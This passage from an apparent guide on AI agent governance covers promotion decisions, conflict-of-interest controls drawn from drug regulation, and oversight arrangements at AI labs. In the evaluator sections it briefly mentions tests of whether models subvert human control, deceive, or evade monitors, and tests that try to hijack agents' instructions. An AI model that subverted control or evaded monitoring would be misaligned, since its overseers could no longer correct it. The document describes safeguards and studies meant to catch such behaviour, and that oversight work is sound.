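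The retailer could run a similar survey, asking customers to choose between an answer in two days and an answer in two minutes with a slightly higher risk of a wrongful refusal. Option B adds a risk of about 0.4% for each customer who gets a faster answer, and the committee's weights imply that customers would accept up to 1%. If serious errors still count as about five wrongful refusals each, B is better than A as long as customers would accept more than about 0.54%. If surveyed customers would accept only 0.3%, the committee should prefer A.

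An average would still hide the customers who want no extra risk. The retailer could let them ask for a clerk when they submit a claim, so that only customers who are happy with the exchange take part.

### What happens when commercial value gets a weight

Suppose the business owner proposes commercial value as a fourth criterion. The retailer saves nothing under A, $18,000 a week under B and $30,000 under C, so the scores are 0, 60 and 100. The other three weights shrink in proportion to make room. If commercial value carries a share *w* of the total weight, the new totals are:

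A = 70 − 70*w*

B = 81 − 21*w*

C = 58 + 42*w*

C overtakes B when 58 + 42*w* is greater than 81 − 21*w*, which happens once *w* exceeds 23/63, or about 37%.

| Weight on commercial value | A | B | C | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70 | 81 | 58 | B |
| 20% | 56 | 76.8 | 66.4 | B |
| 40% | 42 | 72.6 | 74.8 | C |
| 60% | 28 | 68.4 | 83.2 | C |

The agent and its error rates are the same in every row. C ranks first in the last two rows only because the retailer's savings outweigh its customers' losses.

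The limit of five serious errors a week prevents this. The audits have not ruled out 15 a week under C, so the committee removes C before adding up any totals, however much weight it gives commercial value. The British guidance also allows analysts to drop options that fail a minimum standard before scoring the rest.

The limit on serious errors has to stay separate from the weighted total, because enough weight on commercial value can outweigh a bad score. If the committee instead gave C a 0 for serious errors, C's total without commercial value would fall from 58 to 42, but C would still overtake B once commercial value carried more than about 49% of the weight.

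With C gone, commercial value can only affect the choice between A and B. At the committee's weights it makes no difference, because B is already ahead. It could matter to a committee that cared less about waiting. With weights of 10% for waiting, 40% for wrongful refusals and 50% for serious errors, A would lead B by 90 to 81, and a 13% weight on commercial value would be enough to put B ahead. The retailer's savings would then outweigh 30 more wrongful refusals a week. The committee should therefore use commercial value only to break a tie between options that are about equally good for customers.

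The same caution applies if C later meets the limit. If more audits brought its upper bound down to five serious errors a week, C would score 80 on that criterion, for a total of 74. A weight of only about 15% on commercial value would then put C ahead of B, even though C would still wrongly refuse 30 more claims a week.

The Government Analysis Function keeps money out of the weights. Analysts work out benefits and costs separately, then plot one against the other. They do this mainly to keep cost estimates sound and to fit with other kinds of economic appraisal, but the practice also suits the retailer. B is better than A for customers and saves $18,000 a week, so the committee doesn't have to make a trade-off between them.

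### Objections to the numbers

Totals such as 72.6 and 74.8 look more exact than they are, because the weights are opinions and C's true rate of serious errors could be far below the upper bound of 15. Small mistakes can also change which option wins when the totals are close. In a worked example in *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, raising one weight from 50% to 60% and lowering two others changes the winner, by 83 points to 82.5. But the new winner's score on one criterion is 40 in an early table and 80 in later ones, with no explanation. With the original 40, it would have lost by 75 to 82.5.

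The committee can guard against this by treating small leads as ties and reporting the range of weights over which an option wins. Readers learn more from being told that B beats A whenever waiting carries more than about 19% of the weight than from a score of 81 to 70.

A more serious worry is that people will choose weights to get the answer they want. Anyone who has seen the scores can work out that C wins if commercial value gets a weight of about 37%, then argue that 40% is reasonable. People with no stake in the promotion should therefore set the weights before anyone scores the options. They can do this if the scales don't depend on the options. The FDA similarly advises companies to specify their analyses in advance to reduce bias.

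The auditors, rather than the people who set the weights, should provide the scores, so that nobody can adjust both. The Government Analysis Function also recommends a reviewer from outside the programme, especially when a bad decision would have serious consequences. These precautions are imperfect because everyone can guess that a high weight on waiting will favour more automation, but someone who has not seen the scores cannot pick the exact weight that changes which option wins.

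The same saving can also be counted twice. Suppose the business owner lists both "staff hours saved" and "commercial value", gives each a weight of 20%, and scores both at 0, 60 and 100. The retailer saves money because its clerks work fewer hours, so the two criteria measure the same gain. Their combined weight of 40% makes C win, although B would have stayed ahead with either one alone. Nixon and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out effects that were only proxies for others on their list. The committee can check for double counting by asking, for any two criteria, whether one could improve while the other stayed the same.

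Averages can also hide rare catastrophes. In the natalizumab analysis, PML had more than half of the total weight, but it was so rare that it reduced the net benefit only about half as much as infusion reactions did. Nixon and colleagues acknowledge that drugs usually leave the market because of rare, serious harms, and that their method gives such harms less importance than regulators do when they weigh benefits and risks in their heads. They don't settle which approach is right. People tend to overestimate how likely rare events are, but the two patient representatives may also have given PML too little weight.

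The refund agent could have the same problem. If it exposed customers' bank details once in a million requests, it would cause an average of 0.01 leaks a week. Even if the committee thought one leak was as bad as 100 serious errors, the risk would take only 1.6 points off an option's total, far less than B's 11-point lead over A. The calculation treats a 1% chance of 100 serious errors as equal to one certain serious error, and many people would disagree with that.

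Analysts can allow for this by asking people which gambles they would accept and adjusting the scores to reflect their answers, but that takes more time and skill than most committees have. A minimum requirement, such as giving the agent no access to bank details, is simpler because the committee does not have to decide how many faster refunds would make up for a leak.

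## Keep commercial interest out of the safety judgement

The committee bases its calculations on error counts, audit reports and opinions, and some of the people who supply these would gain if the refund agent got more autonomy. The business owner would get credit for the savings, and an auditor the owner hires may want more work from the same client. Both have a conflict of interest that could bias their judgement of safety.

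People with a commercial interest in a safety judgement seldom need to lie to skew it. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) argues that in medicine, unintentional bias is a bigger danger than lying. When the right answer is unclear, people can sincerely come to believe the one that makes them money.

Drug regulators have dealt with this problem for decades, because companies supply most of the evidence about their own products.

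### Controls in drug safety

| Control | How it works | What it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Experts declare their financial interests before they advise | Hidden bias |
| Recusal | An expert with a conflict stays out of the meeting | Votes that follow money |
| Waiver | The regulator lets an expert with a conflict take part, and explains why | The loss of rare expertise |
| Cooling-off period | An expert who leaves a company waits before judging its drugs | Loyalty to a former employer |
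| Data monitoring committee | Outside experts see a trial's results while it runs, and the company does not | Changes to the trial that suit the company, or harm that nobody notices |
| Named safety person | One person in each company answers for its safety monitoring | Problems that nobody owns |

The FDA takes advice from more than 30 committees of outside experts, who often vote on whether it should approve a drug, but the agency makes the final decision. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, explains how the agency handles members' conflicts of interest. Before a meeting, members declare relevant investments, contracts and grants, including those of their spouses and children. If FDA staff find a conflict, they can exclude the member or seek a waiver. A waiver requires them to decide that the interest is too small to matter or that the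 need for the member's expertise outweighs it.

Recusals and waivers are both uncommon. For 17 meetings on opioids between 2018 and 2025, the FDA sent 496 invitations, which led to 15 recusals and one waiver. The waiver went to a member who owned $25,000 to $50,000 of stock in two competing firms. The cancer drug committee had more of both, with 57 recusals and 24 waivers from 673 invitations.

The FDA relies on what members declare and does not check other sources. Outsiders also cannot tell how it decides whether an interest disqualifies a member. The agency withdrew its published ten-step test for this in 2019 and had not replaced it by March 2026.

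The rules of the European Medicines Agency (2024), in force since May 2025, are stricter. Anyone who currently works for a drug company, advises one on general matters or owns its shares cannot take part in the agency's work. A former employee faces restrictions on work involving the company's drugs for three years after leaving. Members who plan to take an industry job must say so immediately and stop work. The agency publishes its experts' declarations, whereas the FDA keeps members' forms confidential and publishes only the interests behind a waiver. The European rules have a gap, though, because an expert who sells shares in a company faces no restriction afterwards.

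Sometimes the only people who understand a subject have conflicts of interest. The European agency can hear them as "expert witnesses", who give evidence while the company is in the room but take no part in the deliberations. The retailer's business owner knows the refund process better than anyone on the committee, so the owner could likewise explain it and leave before the committee deliberates.

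While a drug trial is running, a data monitoring committee sees how patients in each group are doing and can recommend stopping the trial if the drug proves harmful. The drug company's staff do not see these results, so they cannot adjust the trial to improve them. But the company usually appoints and pays the committee's members, so their independence depends partly on whom it picks.

EU law also requires every company that sells a medicine to have a qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of side effects. This person must live and work in the EU, and the company must give them enough authority to influence how the monitoring works. Regulators then know whom to question. The rule makes this person accountable but not independent, because they still work for the company.

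### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, announced that drug company employees would no longer serve on the agency's advisory committees where the law allowed their removal. He called their membership "a cozy relationship that is concerning to many Americans". The change probably did little to reduce bias in votes, because industry representatives could not vote and everyone knew whom they represented.

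Other ties are harder to see. *Patient and Consumer Reps on FDA Advisory Committees* (Millman, 2026) describes a study that found frequent links between patient and consumer representatives and groups that drug companies fund. At some meetings, more than half of these representatives had such links, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Members of the public who testify may also have conflicts of interest. PharmaVoice reported an analysis of 1,481 testimonies over nine years, in which 43% came from speakers who disclosed a conflict. The FDA encourages these speakers to disclose conflicts but cannot require it.

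The FDA also held five "expert panels" in 2025, which it says fall outside the law on advisory committees. RAPS reported that Daval and Kesselheim questioned whether the panels were lawful, since the law requires public meetings, published documents and advance notice when an agency seeks advice from an outside group. By July 2026 Kyle Diamantas, then acting commissioner, had decided to restore routine use of advisory committees, according to BioCentury's *Peptides, RP1 advisory committees will test FDA's credibility* (2026).

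An FDA panel's meeting on peptides, short chains of amino acids that some pharmacies sell as treatments, showed how much depends on who sits on a committee. BioCentury found that seven panel members had ties to peptide businesses, and RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported that FDA staff had raised concerns about conflicts of interest beforehand. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) reports that the panel narrowly backed wider use of four peptides despite a lack of substantive evidence that they were safe or worked. The members may have voted on their honest reading of the science, but with a close vote and so many business ties, outsiders have no good way to tell.

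### Vioxx

Controls on individual experts would not have been enough for Merck's painkiller Vioxx. Doctors and regulators knew of a possible danger for four years before the drug left the market.

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in May 1999. Older painkillers such as naproxen can cause stomach ulcers, and Merck wanted to show that Vioxx was gentler. In a trial called VIGOR, researchers gave either Vioxx or naproxen to about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. The results, released in 2000, showed that patients on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach problems, but 20 of them had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen.

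The published article included only 17 of the 20, because the researchers had stopped counting heart problems a month before they stopped counting stomach problems. In 2005 the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine* criticised the authors for leaving out the other three. The authors replied that they had followed the trial's plan.

Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, as aspirin does. VIGOR could not test this because none of its patients took a placebo. But naproxen would have had to prevent about 80% of heart attacks to account for the whole difference, far more than aspirin does. Merck's explanation was possible, but it also protected a drug whose sales reached about $2.5 billion a year. The FDA took the question to an advisory committee in February 2001 and added the heart findings to the drug's label in April 2002.

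Merck meanwhile ran another trial comparing Vioxx with naproxen, officially to study stomach problems. Merck's chief scientist counted it among "small marketing studies which are intellectually redundant", according to a footnote in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024).

The APPROVe trial compared Vioxx with a placebo in about 2,600 people to test whether the drug could prevent growths in the colon. Forty-six people on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on the placebo. Naproxen could not explain the difference, because the comparison group took a placebo. The trial's outside monitoring board recommended stopping it, and Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004.

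A dispute inside the FDA became public that November. David Graham, a scientist in its drug safety office, had led a study of patient records that linked high doses of Vioxx to heart disease. He told a Senate committee that senior staff had pressed him to soften his conclusions. The office that approved new drugs also decided what to do if they later proved dangerous, and Graham thought it was reluctant to admit that an approval had been a mistake. An official from that office defended the agency's handling of Vioxx at the same hearing.

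The staff who gave the approval had an interest in the answer even if they owned no Merck shares, because they had their own earlier decision to defend. Financial disclosure would not have revealed that conflict. A manager who has given the refund agent more autonomy will have the same conflict when the first complaints arrive, so someone else should judge whether those complaints are serious.

In *The Future of Drug Safety* (2006), the Institute of Medicine recommended giving the safety office joint authority over action on drugs already on the market and putting one of its staff on every review team. It also recommended that most advisory committee members have no significant ties to the companies concerned, and that companies register their trials and publish the results. It proposed a fixed six-year term for the commissioner to protect them from political pressure.

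Congress adopted part of this in 2007. It gave the FDA power to order new studies and label changes, extended the rules on publishing trial results, and capped the number of waivers, although it removed the cap in 2012. It did not adopt the six-year term. After the FDA got another acting commissioner in December 2026, Gardner (2026) reported in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* that some analysts expect no permanent commissioner during President Trump's current term.

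### Who pays for a trial and what it finds

Because one case cannot show how often money affects evidence, researchers compare trials funded by manufacturers with trials funded by others. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined such comparisons from 75 papers for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence.

| Outcome | Industry-funded studies relative to others (95% interval) | Papers | Quality of the evidence |
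|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on how well the product works | 1.27 times as often (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 | Moderate |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 | Low |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 times as often (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 | Very low |

The first row implies that if 50 of every 100 independently funded studies favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 industry-funded studies would. The estimate in the third row is too imprecise to show a difference in either direction. This matters because an agent review is mainly about harm, and the best evidence of sponsorship bias concerns benefits.

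Ordinary quality checks did not explain the gap. Industry-funded studies did about as well as others on most standard measures and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment). But their written conclusions agreed less often with their results. A committee that reads only the summary of an audit could miss a similar mismatch between the audit's conclusions and its results.

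These comparisons cannot prove that money changed the findings, because companies may fund trials of better drugs or test them against weak competitors. Oostrom found that they do both, and controlled for this by looking at psychiatric drugs that different funders had tested against the same rivals. The manufacturer of the antidepressant Effexor paid for 14 trials against Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12. It did better in one of the three trials paid for by other funders. Across the sample, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial.

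Most of this effect came from selective publication. Trials in which the sponsor's drug did well were more likely to be published, and the effect shrank once Oostrom added unpublished trials. It was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance. Other rules and habits changed around then too, so registration may not explain the whole decline.

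The retailer could fool itself in the same way. An agent that makes serious errors at twice the permitted rate has about a 14% chance of getting through an audit of 2,000 cases with none. If the business owner could commission five such audits and submit only the best, the chance that at least one would be clean is just over half, even if every auditor did the job properly.

### Do financial ties change votes?

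The evidence on advisory committees is more mixed. Lurie and colleagues (2006) studied FDA drug committees from 2001 to 2004, using members' disclosures of their conflicts of interest, which were fairly new. In 2001, Public Citizen, the consumer group where Lurie worked, had threatened to sue the FDA for revealing too little about members' interests.

RAPS reported that the study found only a "weak relationship" between some conflicts of interest and votes, and that a conflict raised the likelihood of support for the drug by about 10%. Excluding every member with a conflict would not have changed the majority's verdict at any meeting.

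*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), a larger study, found that the type of tie matters. It covered 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. Members with ties only to the company seeking approval had about 1.5 times the odds of voting in its favour as members without ties. If members without ties split evenly, that would mean about 60% support among those with ties only to the company. Members who sat on that company's advisory board and no competitor's had about five times the odds of members without ties. Members who also had ties to competitors showed no clear bias, perhaps because their interests partly cancelled out.

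Neither study can show that the money caused the votes. A company may invite experts onto its board because they already like its drug, and a vote for the company may be correct. Later research has not settled the question, and RAPS reported on one paper that argued against money having an effect on votes. The findings still give the retailer a reason to worry most about people who gain only if the agent is promoted. A finance director whose budget also pays for the agent's mistakes has reasons both to promote it and to hold it back.

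### Deadlines and industry fees

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund the FDA's reviews, and in return the agency has agreed to targets for those reviews. The fees now cover roughly two-thirds of what it spends on regulating human drugs. The European Medicines Agency depends on fees for an even larger share of its budget.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drug approvals clustered just before review deadlines. The odds that a drug would later be withdrawn for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in the two months before a deadline as for those approved at other times (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8). The interval is wide because few drugs are ever withdrawn.

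FDA staff disputed the data, and Carpenter's team corrected some of it but stood by the main finding. The deadline may not explain the difference, since difficult drugs take longer to review and may be riskier anyway. But a reviewer with unanswered questions and a day left still has to act, and approving the drug is one way to meet the deadline.

One argument for fees is that they speed up review. In the 1980s, before companies paid them, reviews often took more than two years, which delayed good drugs as well as bad ones. The fees paid for hundreds of extra reviewers. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access under the first fee laws saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety led to the loss of at most about 56,000. Fees also mean that the companies that profit from approval pay for review, instead of taxpayers.

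A company pays the same fee whether the FDA approves its drug or rejects it, and it can't take the application to a more lenient agency in the same country. In these respects the FDA is more independent than an auditor who needs the client's business next year.

Fees can still influence an agency as a whole. Congress renews them every five years, after the FDA negotiates its targets with industry, so companies help decide what counts as good performance. The first fee laws also barred the FDA from spending the money on monitoring drugs after approval, which left that work underfunded during the Vioxx years. The Institute of Medicine's committee preferred to fund safety work from general taxes. Because fees and deadlines arrived together, researchers have had little chance to separate their effects.

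The retailer's business units could reasonably pay for safety reviews, provided they pay into a common budget, the charge doesn't depend on the verdict, and they have no say in the deadline. If the evidence is incomplete at the deadline, the agent should stay at level 2.

### When disclosure backfires

Disclosure is the easiest control to adopt and often the first that people propose. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found in an experiment that disclosure could make advice worse.

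The 147 student participants were either estimators or advisers. Estimators guessed the value of the coins in a jar and earned more for accurate guesses. They saw the jar for about ten seconds from a few feet away. Advisers could examine it closely, and then gave an estimator a written suggestion of its value. The researchers paid one group of advisers for accurate guesses by the estimators. They paid the other two groups more when estimators guessed too high, and told the estimators about this conflict in only one of those groups. The results below come from Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*.

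| Adviser's incentive | Average suggestion (true average $18.16) | Suggestion minus adviser's own private estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | Less than $1 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | More than $7 |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may feel free to push harder once they have warned the other person, and that they may exaggerate because they expect their advice to be discounted. The estimators discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the exaggeration.

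People have trouble ignoring a number even when they know it is unreliable. In another experiment in the dissertation, 112 students answered factual questions, such as how many people live in the United States, after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Their answers shifted toward the suggestions. It made no significant difference whether the researchers said that the number was random or that someone was trying to mislead them. Telling the committee to disregard the $30,000 saving may therefore do little good.

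In other experiments, described by Cain and Banker, disclosure reduced bias when advisers had a reputation to protect, when clients could punish bad advice, or when advisers worked under a strong professional norm. Cain and Banker object that these studies made dishonesty unrealistically easy to spot, because advisers often knew the true answer to within a narrow range. Cain has an earlier result to defend, but the objection does imply that disclosure works better when someone can check the advice afterwards. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy also used coin jars and gave advisers a reputation to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can worsen the problem, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

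The experiments had students make guesses about coins, which is very different from auditors judging refunds, so they don't show that disclosure usually backfires in a workplace. They are still a good reason not to rely on disclosure alone.

### The Gujarat auditors

The best evidence for any control comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor that they choose and pay. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their licence for false reports. Even so, many plants paid less for an audit than the measurements cost, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

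Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They picked about half at random for a new system; 3ie, a research funder that supported the trial, gives the number as 233. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
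- Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the work.
- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a few weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat readings.

Under the old system, 29% of audits wrongly reported that a reading met the legal limit, and many of these false readings were just below the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest people.

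The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, presumably because their owners expected the regulator to learn how much they were really polluting.

Every plant in the new system got all four parts, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues have weaker evidence that the accuracy payments themselves helped. The results may not carry over to every industry, and measuring smoke is more objective than judging a disputed refund. Still, this is the only study here in which researchers randomly changed auditors' incentives in a working system and then measured the harm itself.

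### Rules for the refund agent's review

The table ranks the controls by the strength of the evidence for them, not by their importance. For example, a monitoring board stopped the last Vioxx trial, but nobody has compared similar trials with and without such a board.

| Rank | Control | Evidence | Instruction for an agent review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent assignment, central pay and repeat checks | Randomised field experiment; parts not separable | Draw auditors by lot, pay them a flat fee from a central budget, and have someone else repeat one audit in five |
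| 2 | Registration in advance | Comparisons of the same drugs under different funders | Register every test before it starts, and report all the results |
| 3 | Keeping the money out of sight | Laboratory experiments on misleading numbers; indirect | Fix the safety finding before reviewers see the revenue or savings forecast |
| 4 | Recusal | Studies of votes; mixed results | Let people who gain only from promotion give evidence, but not vote |
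| 5 | Freedom from deadlines | Observational and disputed | If time runs out, leave the agent at its present level |
| 6 | Separate safety staff, monitoring boards and a named safety person | Cases and long practice, without comparison groups | Name one person who can stop the agent and who did not approve its promotion |
| 7 | Disclosure alone | Experiments that conflict | Record every interest, then apply the other controls anyway |

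The retailer can combine most of these in one review. The internal audit department registers the plan, including the number of cases and the limit of five serious errors a week, and draws the auditors' names. The auditors judge each case from the original documents. A second auditor rejudges one in five cases without seeing the first verdict. If the first auditor let ten serious errors through, an accurate second auditor would have an 89% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

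The auditors next record whether the agent meets each minimum requirement, then sign and date the finding. The finance department gives the committee the savings sheet only after they have signed. Anyone who then wants to change the finding must bring new evidence about the agent's errors, and the committee keeps both versions. Benefits to customers stay in the benefit-risk table.

Reviewers who haven't seen the $30,000 figure will still guess that automation saves money, but without the figure they can't work out what a longer audit would cost. Whoever queues agents for review may need to see it, so that person should not take part in the safety finding.

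The Agentic Trust Framework requires the business owner's signature. The retailer can keep this signature as confirmation that the business wants the change and will pay for its safeguards, as long as the retailer doesn't treat it as evidence that the agent is safe.

These precautions cost money, and a small company may have no internal audit department. It could exchange auditors with another firm, or hire one for a fixed fee through its accountants rather than through the team that runs the agent. For an agent that would save $300 a week, even this may cost more than the promotion is worth. In that case, the company can keep the agent at its current level of autonomy.

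## Choose who decides

Independent auditors can estimate how often the refund agent makes serious errors, but someone still has to decide whether to promote it. Whoever decides should understand the evidence, be able to refuse, and answer for the result. What they stand to gain also matters, because people who profit from a promotion find it hard to judge its safety fairly.

| Candidate | Knowledge | Incentives | Power to refuse | Accountability |
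|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business owner | Knows the work and the customers best | Gains from the savings or sales | Can decline to propose a promotion | Answers to senior managers, mainly for results |
| Internal safety officer | Knows the tests and incidents | Gets blamed for accidents but seldom for delay; depends on the company for a job | Whatever the company grants | Answers to the chief executive or the board |
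| Board or trust | Knows mostly what managers report | Directors want the company to prosper; trustees may have no stake | Can overrule managers | Directors answer to shareholders, trustees to the terms of the trust |
| Outside auditor | Knows the methods and sees what the company shows | Wants to work with the company again | Usually none | Answers to its client and risks its reputation |
| Regulator | Compares many companies but knows each one less well | Fears a public disaster; faces pressure from industry and politicians | Whatever the law grants | Answers to legislators and courts |

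A business owner's refusal to give an agent more autonomy is more credible than the same owner's approval, because refusing costs the owner money. The owner should therefore be able to block the change alone, but should need someone else's agreement to approve it. A safety officer is biased toward delay, because nobody blames the officer for slow refunds, so someone else should ask whether a delay is hurting customers.

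### Two signatures at a deployer

The Agentic Trust Framework adds the security team's signature only from level 3. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a proposal for financial institutions, requires a second signature earlier, when the institution first rates how much harm an agent could do. The business owner scores the agent's impact from 1 to 10, and the chief risk officer or a delegate must countersign. An agent that only looks up information scores 1, one that makes recommendations to a human decision-maker scores 5, and one that can trade or decide on credit without human confirmation scores 10. A separate five-point scale rates autonomy, from agents that need approval for every action to agents whose individual actions no human reviews.

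The scores help determine how much testing an agent gets. Agents in the highest risk tier must face attacks that try to hijack their instructions, while those in the lowest tier need only a check of their outputs. A business owner can save time and money by scoring an agent too low. A chief risk officer has less reason to do so, because the job is to prevent losses rather than to increase sales. Narayanan and Nagaraj tested their framework on 17 simulated agents, so their results don't show whether risk officers would challenge business owners in practice.

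Requiring a second reviewer's approval helps only if that reviewer judges the case separately. Suppose each reviewer approves an unsafe agent one time in five. If their mistakes are independent, both approve it one time in 25. If the second reviewer trusts the first, the rate stays at one in five. Requiring both approvals also blocks more safe agents. If each reviewer independently refuses a safe agent one time in ten, at least one of them will refuse it 19% of the time (1 − 0.9²).

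### Who decides at Anthropic and OpenAI

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that follow from it. Before deciding, they receive a Risk Report from the company's experts, along with criticism the experts have collected from colleagues. After deciding, they share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors and whose members have no financial stake in the company.

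The board and the trust must approve the report themselves if a marginal risk argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. An extra check makes sense here because that argument involves competition, and with it the company's commercial position. But someone has to judge whether that role is "major", and the executives who want to proceed will often be the ones describing it.

The policy applies to some decisions about autonomy as well as releases. For example, a Risk Report must cover any internal model that Anthropic is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

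The outside organisation, the individuals who do the review and everyone above them in its management must have no financial interest in Anthropic. None of these individuals may have a close personal relationship with anyone at Anthropic, and the trust must approve the choice of reviewer. However, the policy requires an outside review only if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that readers could not judge the risk for themselves. Reviewers publish their opinion but cannot block a decision.

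Their criticism can still change what the company publishes. METR (2026) reviewed the section on the risks of automating AI research in Anthropic's February report. Anthropic then planned changes to the public report, and METR published its original review and an updated one, and explained the differences.

OpenAI's arrangement is similar. Under its Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether to deploy a model and accepts any remaining risk. The board can reverse the decision. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. Under a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, this committee can halt a release even when the company's thresholds would allow it.

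On paper, the committee has the strongest internal power to refuse at either company, but its independence is less certain. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website critical of the company, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the profit-making company. The site also reports doubts about whether a few part-time directors can do the committee's work. Those doubts are reasonable, because a committee that depends on executives for information may not learn of a problem in time to stop it.

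### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company, with access to its systems and staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model start too late. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, happened during development. A test of the final model also can't show whether a company's monitors cover all its internal uses.

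Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) says the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

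Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison is fair about access, but it overstates METR's power, because a bank examiner's agency can order the bank to change. METR can publish a damning report, but Anthropic still makes the decision.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic.

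| Evaluator | What it assesses | Access | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Internal tools, offices and staff | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether monitors would notice | Selected models, training records and pre-approved staff | It may not freely publish what staff say |
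| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Versions of the model, records of training and tests, and monitoring data | The first phase covers one training run |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | A few models, their unedited reasoning and selected tests | It may not publish results on internal-only models |
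| Goodfire, at OpenAI | What happens inside a model during training | The model's internal workings | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

These are pilots. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access for Transluce staff, starting in early December, and states that this access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

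#### Payment and conflicts of interest

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies supply access and let it use their models for free, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Transluce is also unpaid for its pilot, though OpenAI covers computing and equipment. Apollo Research usually asks for a fair market price. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on the result and removes anyone with a financial interest in the company from the evaluation.

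Refusing payment removes one motive to please the company but leaves another, because the evaluator still needs the company to grant access. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a deeper assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. So while Transluce writes its first report, OpenAI can still decide how much access to give it for the second. Evaluators who refuse payment also need donors, who may not be able to support evaluators at every AI company. The auditors in the Gujarat experiment avoided both problems, because they were paid from a central pool and the plants could not choose them.

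Commercial firms are entering this work too. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for evaluation. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has a commercial reason to want them to trust AI systems. It may still be fit to test models, but Anthropic would be wise not to rely on it alone to judge whether a model is safe. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators should see.

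OpenAI's protocols provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Cooling-off periods matter because AI companies and evaluators hire from the same small group of specialists, and an assessor who hopes to join OpenAI next month has a reason to be lenient. The European Medicines Agency's three-year restriction on former drug company employees may be too long for such a small field, but even a few months would rule out negotiating a job during an assessment. OpenAI also approves Transluce's embedded staff in advance. It may screen them for conflicts of interest, security and confidentiality, which is reasonable, but it could use the same power to keep out a known critic.

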